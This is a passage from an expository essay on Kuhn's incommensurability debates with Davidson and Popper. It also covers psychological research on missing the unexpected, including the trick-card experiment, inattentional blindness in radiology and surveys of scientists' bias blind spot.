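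Davidson then considered partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch sails by, and your friend admires the "yawl", which is a different kind of boat. He may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use the word differently from you. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. We can judge this only because we assume he is right about most things. Davidson called this assumption charity, and he thought nobody could interpret anyone without it. He also argued that no evidence can settle whether people who think differently from us have different beliefs or different concepts.

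Davidson wrote that Kuhn is "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and that he does it in our own post-revolutionary language. Hilary Putnam made a similar complaint in 1981, calling it incoherent to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Oprea (2025), in *On the origins of the idea of a conceptual scheme*, complains that Davidson never makes his target clear. Davidson called the idea of a conceptual scheme a dogma of empiricism, yet he mainly associated it with Kuhn and Feyerabend, both opponents of empiricism.

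### Learning a language without translating it

In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), Kuhn replied that his critics had confused translating an old theory with interpreting it. He held that a historian can and must interpret the theory in a later language, but cannot translate it into that language. Melogno (2020) confirms that Kuhn drew the distinction to answer Davidson and Putnam.

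Kuhn's explanation was that a person can learn a language without being able to translate it. A child learns a first language without having another to translate it into. In 1990 Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and none of them matches the English "mat". A French speaker can learn when to say "the cat sat on the mat", but no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations. In Kuhn's terms, she has become bilingual. A historian who has learned Aristotle's vocabulary is bilingual too, and must always remember which community is speaking.

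When Kuhn explained to modern readers that Aristotle's "motion" includes a child's growth, he was teaching them a new use of an English word. Davidson could answer that if English can be extended this way, it can express both schemes. Kuhn would reply that English can't use both classifications at once, because of the no-overlap principle.

Davidson and Kuhn disagree less than their slogans suggest. Davidson accepted that one language may have simple terms that another cannot match, provided that the two share enough for us to notice the mismatch. Kuhn held that lexicons must overlap in major ways, or nobody could learn a second one. They still differ over whether a mismatch such as "planet" is a difference of concepts or of beliefs, and Ptolemy's sentence "the sun is a planet" shows how hard this is to settle. He was right if he meant that the sun shifts its position against the stars, but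 wrong if he meant that it circles the Earth. He believed both, so we cannot tell from the sentence alone which was the meaning and which was the opinion.

Davidson's argument and Kuhn's practice as a historian both count against the idea that a framework could be so closed that no outsider could understand it. But Davidson's argument does not show that people inside a framework notice what they take for granted. An interpreter may be able to state a difference that the speaker has never thought about.

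### Popper and the myth of the framework

Karl Popper rejected the idea that we cannot escape our frameworks, which he called the myth of the framework. In his reply to Kuhn at the 1965 London conference, published in 1970, he conceded that we are always prisoners of our theories, expectations and language, but argued that we can break out at any time if we try. We would then be in another framework, but it would be a roomier one, and we could break out of that too. He pointed out that even very different languages can be translated, and that many Hopi and Chinese speakers have mastered English.

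Kuhn answered that if people could leave their frameworks so easily, his critics should have had no special difficulty stepping into his, but they had plainly failed. This is poor evidence, because his use of "paradigm" in twenty-two ways could also explain some of the misunderstanding. He had a stronger answer to the example of the Hopi speakers. People who have mastered English as a second language may still be unable to translate everything they say in their first language into English.

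Popper was right that people can leave a framework, and Kuhn had done something like it in reading Aristotle. But in saying that we can do so "if we try," Popper assumed that people know what to try. People can't deliberately give up an assumption until they know they hold it. Kuhn asked about Aristotle's mechanics because he did not know that mechanics was the wrong subject.

Kuhn was also an outsider, so his success in understanding Aristotle does not contradict his claim that normal scientists rarely notice their own commitments. He had no career in Aristotelian physics to protect, and his lectures gave him a reason to puzzle over a book that a working physicist could ignore. The objection that, by his own thesis, he should have been unable to see old paradigms is fair only against the strongest statements in *Structure*, such as the one that scientists in rival paradigms work in different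 worlds.

### Five values that all scientists share

If rival communities classify things differently, they need some other basis for choosing between theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn proposed five values that he thought all scientists share. A good theory should be accurate, consistent both internally and with other accepted theories, and broad in scope, with consequences beyond the data it was meant to explain. It should also be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected, and fruitful, leading to new research.

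Kuhn gave three reasons why these values do not settle a choice between theories. Scientists may disagree about what a value means, how far a theory satisfies it, and how much it should count when it conflicts with another value. He illustrated this with the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was also inconsistent with the physics of the time, which relied on the Earth being at the centre to explain why stones fall. Which system was simpler depended on what an astronomer counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of its movements, while Ptolemy needed two.

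An astronomer in 1560 could therefore prefer either system without making a mistake. Kuhn did not think this made the choice arbitrary, because the values still rule out many theories, and later work can change the balance, as Kepler's did. But scientists who agree on the five values may reach different verdicts without realising that they are counting different things. Asking what each side was counting in an argument about simplicity could reveal such an assumption.

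The values are harder to examine. Kuhn thought they define science, so an enterprise with different values would not be science. Feminist and post-colonial writers have argued that scientists should adopt different values. If Kuhn is right, this proposal comes from outside science, and scientists have an easy excuse for ignoring it.

### The last writings

When Kuhn died in 1996, he left an unfinished book, *The Plurality of Worlds*, which was published in 2022 with lectures he had given in London in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book uses developmental psychology to explain where lexicons come from. Infants can follow objects and recognise kinds before they can speak, and Kuhn took these abilities to be products of evolution. An object follows a single path through space and time, without splitting or merging with another. Kuhn thought the no-overlap principle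 for kinds grew out of this. On his account, language refines and restructures what infants start with, and science does the same to ordinary language.

If Kuhn was right, scientists resist mixing two classifications because of how human minds develop, and better training would not change this. But the evidence concerns infants and everyday objects, so it does not show that adults cannot keep two classifications in mind and switch between them, as Kuhn's own bilingual historian does. Philosophers were already debating his comparison between science and biological evolution before 2022, and some doubted that it justified his view of progress rather than just describing it. In the book, Kuhn goes further and claims that evolution partly explains how science changes.

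McDowell (2025) offers a more practical account of how people come to understand a past vocabulary. He argues that knowing the definitions and what the words refer to is not enough, and that we have to recognise the problems the classification was developed to solve. This fits Kuhn's experience in 1947 well. Kuhn already had the text and the dictionary meanings, and Aristotle began to make sense once Kuhn saw that the problem was change in general.

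### Could an insider do the same?

In 1947 Kuhn uncovered one of his own assumptions. He had assumed that Aristotle and Newton were working on the same subject, and he realized from an old book that they were not. The discovery changed his view of history but gave him no reason to doubt modern physics. He also came to share a reading of Aristotle that, as Byrne points out, was standard among historians of the period and appears in several well-known histories of science. Kuhn knew it was standard but seems not to have questioned it.

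Kuhn's advice to students is also hard to apply to one's own field. He tells them to start from passages that seem absurd, but a textbook written within the reader's own framework contains few. Physicists in Aristotle's tradition had no reason to puzzle over his remarks on position. An insider needs another starting point, such as an anomaly or a rival theory.

Copernicus found one such assumption as an insider. He had learned Ptolemy's classification of the planets as a student before he took the sun and the moon out of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his system attracted astronomers partly because it removed the equant, a device that Ptolemy had added to make his planetary motions fit. Copernicus was trying to solve a technical problem in astronomy, and the new meaning of "planet" followed from his solution. Kuhn thought that scientists always work this way, judging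 one proposed change at a time while holding their other beliefs fixed. They can examine any belief this way, but not all of them at once.

People who change frameworks may forget the old one. In 1900 Max Planck introduced a unit of energy to explain the radiation from a hot cavity. Kuhn argued in a 1978 book that Planck was only dividing up a continuous range of energies for calculation and did not accept real jumps in energy until 1908, after Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest had insisted on them. Later in life Planck believed he had been more revolutionary than this. Some historians reject Kuhn's reading and think Planck left the question open in 1900. But if Kuhn was right, Planck misread his own papers much as Kuhn had first misread Aristotle.

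Scientists can find people with a different lexicon without going back to antiquity. Kuhn came to believe that neighbouring specialties also classify things differently. For example, a chemist and a physicist disagreed about whether a helium atom is a molecule. Each could show the other an assumption that colleagues in the same field would miss. But Kuhn also thought that specialties make progress partly because their vocabularies keep them apart, and he wrote that he greeted this conclusion "with mixed feelings".

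## Playing cards and hidden gorillas: experiments on missing the unexpected

Unlike historians, experimenters can plant something unexpected and count the people who miss it. Because they know what is there, they have the outside check that Kuhn said scientists lack in their own work.

People can miss something because they expect something else or because their attention is elsewhere. A paradigm can cause both. But card players and motorists also have expectations and limited attention without having a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, so experiments on expectation or attention are only indirect evidence about paradigm blindness.

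### Cards with the wrong colours

In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman reported the experiment that Kuhn made famous. Twenty-eight students from Harvard and Radcliffe looked at playing cards through a tachistoscope, a device that shows a picture for a fraction of a second. Each student saw five cards, including one to four trick cards, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The psychologists showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After each glimpse, the students reported everything they had seen. Two correct answers in a row counted as recognition.

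Students needed to see a normal card for an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise it, and a trick card for 114. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards after seeing them for one second.

Bruner and Postman sorted the reactions into four kinds. In a *dominance* reaction, the student saw a trick card as a normal one. Someone looking at the red six of spades would confidently report a six of spades or a six of hearts, depending on whether they went by shape or colour. All but one student did this at least once. In a *compromise*, the student reported something between the actual card and the one they expected. Half the students did this with red spades and clubs, describing the colour as purple, rusty black, olive drab or black in red light.

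Sixteen students experienced *disruption*, in which they became unable to tell what the card was. One of them, shown a red spade for 300 milliseconds, could no longer make out its suit or colour and ended by saying, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!" Nobody reacted this way to a normal card. The last kind of reaction was correct *recognition*, which often came as a shock ("Good Lord, what have I been saying?"). Some students recognised the card gradually, reporting a red tint that deepened from one exposure to the next.

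Some students felt that something was wrong with a card before they recognised it, but could not say what. Six of them fixed on a detail that card players seldom notice. In the upper half of a card, hearts point down and spades point up. A student who took black hearts for spades might therefore complain that the spades were upside down. The students were right about the orientation, which revealed the trick, but two of the six never recognised their cards.

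Other students never became suspicious. One called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row, and in six cases a student gave wrong answers of this sort for more than fifty exposures without ever identifying the card. Bruner and Postman thought that a guess tends to stick once it has received a little confirmation. A black three of hearts confirms much of the guess "three of spades" because the number and colour are right and the shape is similar.

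In a smaller trial they used two cards from a magic shop, one of which had eleven diamonds but was labelled as a fifteen. Students often began by correctly doubting the number, but then came to doubt the suit, then the colour, and a few even the size of the card. People who know that something is wrong may still question the wrong thing, as Priestley and his contemporaries did when they kept adjusting the properties of phlogiston.

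Students recognised trick cards much faster once they had already seen one. A student whose first card was a trick card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it. After one earlier trick card the figure fell to 230 milliseconds, and after two or three it fell to 84. Practice on normal cards did not help. Students who had seen one or more normal cards first needed 420 milliseconds, but the difference from 360 could be due to chance. The direction of the effect is clear, although these figures cannot be simple averages over the same cards as the 114 milliseconds above, because even if every student had seen four trick cards, the average would be about 190.

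Bruner and Postman admitted that they could not fully separate the effect of expecting trick cards from the effect of practice with the tachistoscope. They argued that practice could not be the main cause, since practice on normal cards had not helped students recognize a trick card. If they were right, people who have noticed one of their own mistakes find the next surprise more easily. But every trick card in the main experiment broke the same rule, so the students had learned only which rule to distrust. Similarly, a chemist who finds one false assumption about gases does not learn from it where the next one is.

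### What remains of Kuhn's use of the cards

Kuhn described the experiment in the sixth chapter of *Structure* and wrote that it deserved to be far better known. He saw in it the stages of a scientific discovery. At first people experience only what they expect, even where they will later observe an anomaly. Then they become aware that something is wrong, and they adjust their categories until they come to expect the anomaly. He offered the comparison "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind".

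The students had an easier task than Lavoisier. They already had the ideas "red" and "spade" and only had to combine them in an unfamiliar way, whereas Lavoisier had to form the idea of a gas that nobody had described. Their expectation also came from ordinary card games, and they had no stake in its being right. The experiment tests expectation, and the students resemble scientists mainly in having learned their categories through long practice rather than from a stated rule.

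Later psychologists doubted parts of the result. Bruner and Postman had failed to persuade a playing-card company to print the trick cards, so they used poster paint, and the red came out slightly muddy. They painted the normal red cards in the same colour for a fair comparison. Among cards that drew at least one compromise reaction, students gave such reactions on 63% of the exposures before recognition for red trick cards, 32% for normal red cards and 12% for black trick cards. Normal black cards drew none. The muddy paint therefore seems to account for part of the effect. Kempen, Hermans and colleagues (1969), in *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception*, pointed out that a student who reported a brownish-red spade may simply have described the card correctly. When they removed this and other flaws in the method, the compromise reactions disappeared.

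The paint cannot explain the dominance reactions, which were as common with black trick cards as with red ones. A further re-examination, Horner and Tung's *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (2011), bears on Bruner and Postman's conclusion that people resist recognising the unexpected. The entry on *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's public catalogue of replications quotes the re-examination as "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities" and classes its outcome as mixed.

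Students could be slow to recognise a trick card even if they weren't resisting the evidence. Suppose a student is sure that a card is black, and her glimpse of its shape favours a heart over a spade by ten to one. If she starts out thinking that a black card is a thousand times likelier to be a spade than a heart, she should still answer "spade", at odds of a hundred to one. After meeting a few trick cards, she might think a spade only three times likelier. The same glimpse should then lead her to answer "heart", at odds of ten to three. She uses poor evidence sensibly both times, yet she recognises later trick cards more quickly than the first.

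This explanation works less well for the student who gave the same wrong answer 44 times, because the evidence for a heart should have grown stronger as the exposures got longer. But the procedure may have encouraged such repetition, because each student committed to an answer after a very poor glimpse and then saw the same card repeatedly. Kempen and colleagues also objected to this feature of the method, and replaced the rising series of exposures with a task in which observers choose between alternatives.

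Kuhn's historical argument does not depend on the card experiment, which still works as a metaphor for discovery. But his suggestion that the experiment reveals something about the mind has lost much of its support, because it requires that the students resisted the evidence, not just that they had too little of it. The difference matters to researchers trying to detect their own assumptions, because more evidence can help if they have too little but may not help if they resist it.

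### Does belief change what people see?

A student who calls a black heart a spade may have seen a spade, seen a blur and guessed, or seen the card correctly and misremembered it a moment later. Her report is the same in each case, so we cannot tell from the card experiment whether her expectation altered her perception or only her answer.

Philosophers and psychologists call the first possibility, that a person's beliefs can change perception itself, *cognitive penetrability*. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Influences on Observation* (Brewer and Loschky, 2005) traces the question from Hanson and Kuhn to an exchange in the 1980s between the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland. Fodor held that beliefs do not penetrate perception, and Churchland held that observation depends heavily on theory.

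Fodor used optical illusions to argue that beliefs do not reshape perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. People who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer. Churchland answered that perception is more flexible than this suggests. People who wear lenses that turn the visual world upside down are helpless at first, but after days of practice they can get about normally.

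The lenses and the illusion involve different processes. People adapt to the lenses through long practice and cannot do so by changing their beliefs. Kuhn's claim was also about practice, so he could accept Fodor's point about the illusion and still be right about training.

If Fodor is right that beliefs cannot influence perception, a scientist with a false theory can still see things that contradict it. Flamsteed, for example, recorded usable positions for an object he had misidentified. But knowing that a perception is wrong will not correct it, so one needs an independent check, such as a ruler. Kuhn reported that Postman, who knew all about the cards and the apparatus, still found the trick cards acutely uncomfortable to look at.

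The card results suggest that expectation has most influence when the evidence is poor. It usually determined what the students reported after a 30-millisecond glimpse, but seldom did after a full second, when they got about nine out of ten trick cards right. Maskelyne also had poor evidence when he viewed Uranus through a telescope that could not show its disc. Much research takes place near the limits of instruments, so expectation can have a lot of influence in science, whether it alters perception or only the judgement that follows. Better instruments would then reduce this influence, as Herschel's telescope did.

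### Looking straight at a gorilla

People sometimes fail to notice things even when the evidence is clear. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published an experiment in which people watched a film of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes made by the team in white. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked into the game, thumped their chest and walked off. About half of the viewers did not notice. Hardly anyone who watches the film without counting misses the gorilla.

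*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something fully visible and unexpected while attending to something else. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that Simons co-wrote, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) stress that what people miss must be unexpected. People who know that something odd may appear keep some attention free for it, so the test no longer measures inattentional blindness. Experimenters can therefore use each participant only once.

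The task affects which surprises people notice. When participants in one laboratory study tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones, they noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. When they tracked the white shapes, the pattern reversed. Intelligence seems to make little difference. Simons and other researchers combined 74 samples from 38 articles and found little sign that standard measures of cognitive ability predict who will notice an unexpected object, though the same measures predict performance on many other tests of attention. If the same is true of researchers at work, recruiting more intelligent people would not protect a field from missing the unexpected.

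In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether trained observers would do better at their own job than viewers of the basketball film had done at an unfamiliar task. They asked 24 radiologists to look through chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked directly at it. None of 25 people without medical training saw it.

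The eye movements rule out the simplest explanation, that the radiologists never looked at the right place, so the failure came somewhere between looking and reporting. Hults and colleagues note that Drew and colleagues asked their participants three increasingly specific questions but did not state exactly which answers counted as noticing. In a larger study with a similar result, De Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray, and only 34 of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees mentioned it. These participants had a patient's whole case to assess and could report the gorilla only when asked for comments at the end of the survey, so some may have seen it and said nothing.

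Radiologists also overlook things that matter to patients, not just irrelevant shapes like the gorilla, which it may be efficient to ignore. In another study, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass, and fifteen failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where radiologists don't need to look for lung nodules. Hults and colleagues count such cases as weaker evidence of inattentional blindness, because a radiologist always has some reason to watch for other diseases. But these cases are closer to what happens in research, because a scientist searching for one effect also has a general duty to report others.

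People can stop searching once they have found something. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a classification of 1269 errors from a US Army medical centre. In 22% of them, the radiologist found one abnormality but did not go on to find another. In 42%, the radiologist failed to report something visible.

Doctors find much more when they know what they are looking for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain and nerve specialists in which each of 60 patients had at least one known lesion. Radiologists who read the MRI scans in the routine way missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two others, who were told to look for that kind of lesion, found at least one in 55 or 56 patients on average. Likewise, people who were slow to recognise a red spade would have been quicker if they had expected one.

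Brady reports a similar comparison, in which researchers collected earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the diagnoses found signs of cancer in 41% of the images, while reviewers who knew about the later findings saw them in 75%. Some of the difference must come from looking in the right place, but some may be *hindsight bias*, in which people who know an outcome wrongly believe they would have predicted it. Once somebody points out a tumour on an X-ray, a jury with no medical training can see it, and then finds it hard to understand how a specialist missed it. Readers of the history of science are in the same position, since Priestley's fixed proportions look like an obvious mistake to anyone who has learned how oxygen reacts with nitric oxide.

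The evidence on expertise is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. According to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the film, but expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues suggest that experts may notice more because they have a clearer idea of what is normal and may have attention to spare, while novices may notice more because they do not yet know which parts of an image to ignore, and so may look at all of it.

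The police officers' results fit Kuhn's view that precise expectations help people notice novelty, because guns matter to their work and they have learned to look for them. Drew and colleagues instead tested attention, in radiologists whose training had directed it well for the job they were doing. The gorilla contradicted no belief about lungs and no prediction the radiologists had made. The result shows that a skilled observer can look directly at a measurement without it having any effect, as Le Monnier's notebooks also suggest, but it does not show that radiologists share a false assumption.

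### A gorilla in the data

Scientists spend more time on data than on images that flash past, and they can return to data as often as they like, so two computational biologists extended the gorilla experiment to data analysis. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset that supposedly listed the body mass index and one day's step count of 1786 people, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group to test three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and that men who walked more had a higher one. They also asked this group whether anything else followed from the data. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the dataset.

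Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index saw a waving gorilla. The students with hypotheses very often answered their questions by calculation, which didn't require a plot. Yanai and Lercher report that the students without hypotheses were almost five times as likely to find the gorilla.

That figure is an odds ratio of 4.8, which overstates the difference in probability. If 25% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the others did, or about two and a half times the share. The experiment was also small, with 33 students, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

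The two groups differed in workload as well as frame of mind. The students with hypotheses had three extra calculations to do, and may have stopped afterwards because they were tired or thought they had done enough. A third group with three routine tasks and no hypotheses would have helped to separate these explanations. Yanai and Lercher also noticed that the students with hypotheses were about twice as likely to give up early or not start at all. That difference could easily be chance, but if it was real, the students who remained in the two groups may not have been comparable.

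Yanai and Lercher divide research into day science, in which researchers test a definite idea, and night science, in which they look for ideas to test. They drew the lesson that a researcher with a hypothesis should still explore the data from as many sides as possible, but treat whatever turns up as something to test later, because exploration also produces many false patterns.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), including the physiologist Denis Noble and the mathematician George Ellis, replied in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis. They argued that every way of looking at data depends on some expectation of what matters, even if it is only a hunch or a choice of statistical tool, and that this expectation affects what researchers find. They pointed to gravitational waves, which physicists detected in 2015 with instruments they had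 built because theory predicted the waves. The analysis compares the signal with calculated examples of what colliding black holes should produce.

They also thought the gorilla was a poor stand-in for a discovery. Everybody can recognise a gorilla, whereas a scientist who finds something new has no existing picture to match it against. A gorilla in health data means nothing, just as a gorilla-shaped cloud means nothing to a meteorologist. They compared the experimenters to magicians, who direct the audience's attention elsewhere and then reveal what it missed. Radiologists would presumably have found the gorilla if someone had asked them to look for an animal.

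In *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher answered that their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover every thought. They had used it to mean an idea that someone sets out to test. They had never denied that researchers need background knowledge, and had written that people recognise a surprising pattern only by comparing it with what they expect. They agreed that the hypotheses were a distraction, because they had designed the experiment to test whether hypotheses distract. The gorilla was only a way to record whether a student had plotted the data. As for meteorologists and clouds, they said that the shape of a cloud of data points matters a great deal to an analyst because it can show clusters and outliers.

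They took one of their examples from Noble's career. His colleagues had measured an electrical current in the heart that no hypothesis had predicted. It switched on in an unexpected way, and the laboratory nicknamed it the "funny" current. A year later one of those colleagues, Dario DiFrancesco, proved that it came from a different class of protein channel, and he and Noble spent the next five years rebuilding the mathematical theory of heart rhythm.

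Yanai and Lercher are more convincing about their own experiment. They varied whether students had a particular idea to test, which can make a difference even if every observer expects something. Felin and colleagues are right that the students without hypotheses still had assumptions. The two sides also agree on more than they admit. Both accept, as Kuhn did, that observers need background knowledge. The heart current looked funny only to people who knew what an ordinary current looks like.

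The dataset experiment is the closest of these to Priestley's mistake with nitric oxide. The students' task affected which analysis they ran, and most of those who missed the gorilla could have seen it at once by drawing the graph. Plotting the data is an easy habit that requires no insight into one's own assumptions, and it would have helped students in either group. But a teacher had given the students their hypotheses only a short time before, and they had no reason to believe them, whereas researchers hold a paradigm for years and share it with their colleagues.

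The design could not easily test an assumption of that sort. Yanai and Lercher measured the effect of having a hypothesis by comparing students who had one with students who did not. They made up the data but told both groups that it described real people. If believing this kept any students from looking harder, it did so in both groups, so comparing them could not reveal the effect. To measure it, Yanai and Lercher would have needed some students who doubted where the data came from.

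## Surveys of scientists: what researchers believe about their own bias

The simplest way to look for one's own assumptions is to think about them. If this worked, researchers would not need rival theories, outsiders or better instruments to find their assumptions. Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own biases, and several teams have asked scientists similar questions.

### The bias blind spot

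In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students. One was taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the next year the psychologists asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap narrowed, but the students still rated themselves less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates. Pronin and colleagues called the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others the *bias blind spot*.

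The students thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastinate, fear public speaking and underestimate how long a task would take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit to these failings because they cannot help noticing them. People know when they have missed a deadline, but they believe their own self-serving excuses. In a survey consistent with this idea, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport claimed to be less prone than others only to biases that are hard to notice in oneself. However, most of those biases were also the more embarrassing ones, so vanity could explain much of the result.

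Telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. In another experiment, 91 students rated themselves on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 said objective measures would rate them less favourably. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and a few thought they had been too modest.

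The psychologists also gave 20 pairs of students a sham test of social intelligence and told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student told she had done well thought the test more valid than her partner did. The students in these pairs then read a description of this bias and saw each other's scores and opinions. On average, they rated the influence of the score on their partner's opinion at 4.30 and on their own at 3.57, on a scale from 1 to 7.

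### Judging oneself by one's thoughts

Pronin (2007) gives two main explanations for the blind spot, apart from the wish to look good. One is the *introspection illusion*, in which people trust their own thoughts and feelings to reveal whether they are biased, although bias usually works without their awareness. A reviewer who wonders whether she rejected a paper out of rivalry searches her mind, finds no rivalry and concludes she was fair. She cannot search a colleague's mind, so she judges him by what he does.

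The other explanation is that people believe they see the world as it is, and think those who see it differently are biased. If people suspect bias only when others disagree with them, researchers who share their paradigm's assumptions have no reason to suspect one another. An outsider who questions those assumptions may seem biased to all of them.

Later experiments give only weak support to the idea that the introspection illusion causes the blind spot. Pronin and Matthew Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection when they judged themselves and more on general behaviour when they judged others. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) asked 404 adults in the United States and Canada how they had made the same kinds of judgements. They said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when they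 judged themselves. How much people relied on introspection to judge themselves accounted for about 1% of the variation in the size of their blind spots.

Intelligence does not protect people either. In that experiment and another with 653 adults, Mandel and colleagues found that people who did better on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20 both times, so reasoning scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in blind spots. An earlier study by Richard West and colleagues found the same, while one by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found almost no relation. Better reasoners might rate themselves as less biased because they are, so Mandel and colleagues also gave people six tasks that usually bring out a bias. The better reasoners did show less bias on three of them, but this did not account for their larger blind spots.

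Mandel and colleagues also suspect that the usual questions produce part of the effect. Researchers typically tell participants that people show a certain bias, then ask how much the average person shows it. Cooperative participants may repeat what they have just heard but still think they are exceptions. In both experiments, about three-quarters of participants rated other people above the midpoint of the scale. The wording of the questions would also explain why the Stanford students, who rated one of their parents too, thought the parent no more biased than themselves.

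The explanation fits the paired experiment less well, because each student judged a particular partner whose score and opinion she could see. But the difference between the bias students saw in themselves and in their partners came mostly from students who believed they had done well. Those who believed they had done badly saw almost as much bias in themselves as in their partners. The blind spot appears reliably in surveys, but psychologists do not yet know how much of it reflects a failure of self-knowledge.

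### What ecologists said

Zvereva and Kozlov (2021), in *Biases in ecological research*, surveyed ecologists about bias in research. In 2019 they sent a questionnaire to about 40 ecologists they knew, who passed it on through mailing lists, and later to 227 others. Of the 779 people who opened it, 308 from 40 countries completed it. Seven of them had never heard of bias in research, which left 301 to answer questions about it.

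Most of the scientists surveyed thought that bias had a medium or high impact on their field. But they were about a third as likely to rate its impact as high in their own studies as in other people's, and seven times as likely to rate it as negligible. This gap was twice as large among senior scientists (more than 20 years after graduating) as among early-career scientists (within 10 years of graduating). It was also twice as large among men as among women, although senior women rated their own work much as senior men did.

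Senior scientists more often described themselves as very well aware of bias, but early-career scientists recognised more kinds of it. Scientists may grow more confident with age, or more confident scientists may be more likely to stay in research. Younger ecologists were also more likely to have learned about bias in university courses, and may stay cautious as they get older. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

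Zvereva and Kozlov's survey recorded what scientists thought of their own work but did not examine the work, so it does not support their conclusion that senior scientists are the most prone to unconscious bias. An earlier experiment by Kozlov and colleagues on insect damage to plants gives better evidence of unconscious bias. Observers who knew about the problem and tried to be unbiased still gave much higher estimates of the damage than observers who worked blind, without the information that could sway them.

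Among the ecologists who answered the survey, 70% named blinding as an important way to avoid bias. Yet Zvereva and Kozlov cite an earlier review that found researchers had used it in only 13% of the studies in ecology, evolution and behaviour that observer bias could have affected. Some of this difference must come from who answered, since people who care about bias are more likely to finish a questionnaire about it. Zvereva and Kozlov go further and treat everyone who opened the survey without finishing it as unaware of bias or unconcerned. That is too harsh, because people abandon questionnaires for many reasons.

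### Hoping for a result

Researchers who study animal minds have long worried about bias, since it is easy to read human thoughts into an animal's behaviour. Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, invited 1001 people who had recently published in six of the field's journals to take a survey. Of those who received the invitation, 210 (21.6%) completed the survey.

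About 39% of the respondents said they often hoped for one result over another, and another 40% said they sometimes did. Most (84%) also said they could often or always set their biases aside and test animals fairly. Both can be true because a researcher can hope for a result and still keep that hope from affecting the data, for example by having a touchscreen run the test. But Farrar and colleagues note that experimenters can strongly influence how animals behave, and that papers in the field rarely report blinding.

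The respondents judged their colleagues more harshly than themselves. While 86% said that their own papers made appropriate claims, 56% thought that other researchers were likely to claim more than their data supported. About 28% said that others often used questionable practices, such as running many analyses and reporting only the ones that worked, but only 20% admitted to using them even sometimes.

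Some of the written comments concerned shared assumptions. Twenty-nine respondents said that bias enters through study design, for instance in the choice of which behaviours to record. One complained that studies in their area replicate well although their assumptions are flawed, and that colleagues treat each replication as further support for the paradigm. We can't tell from the survey whether this person was right, but the comment shows that at least some people inside a field doubt its basic assumptions. Their doubts were about other people's work, which fits the pattern of the ratings.

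The survey also asked about Morgan's canon, a rule from the 1890s against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes if lower ones can account for it. About 70% of respondents agreed that the rule is important when interpreting results. Sixteen respondents, including some who supported the rule, criticised or qualified it in their comments, and some argued that it adds bias because it can lead researchers to underestimate animals. People can argue about this assumption because it was written down and has a name, which most of the commitments Kuhn described lack.

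### The storybook scientist

Scientists also think well of scientists as a group. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* (Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies with 3,278 people on who believes that scientists are unusually objective, rational, open-minded, intelligent, honest and cooperative.

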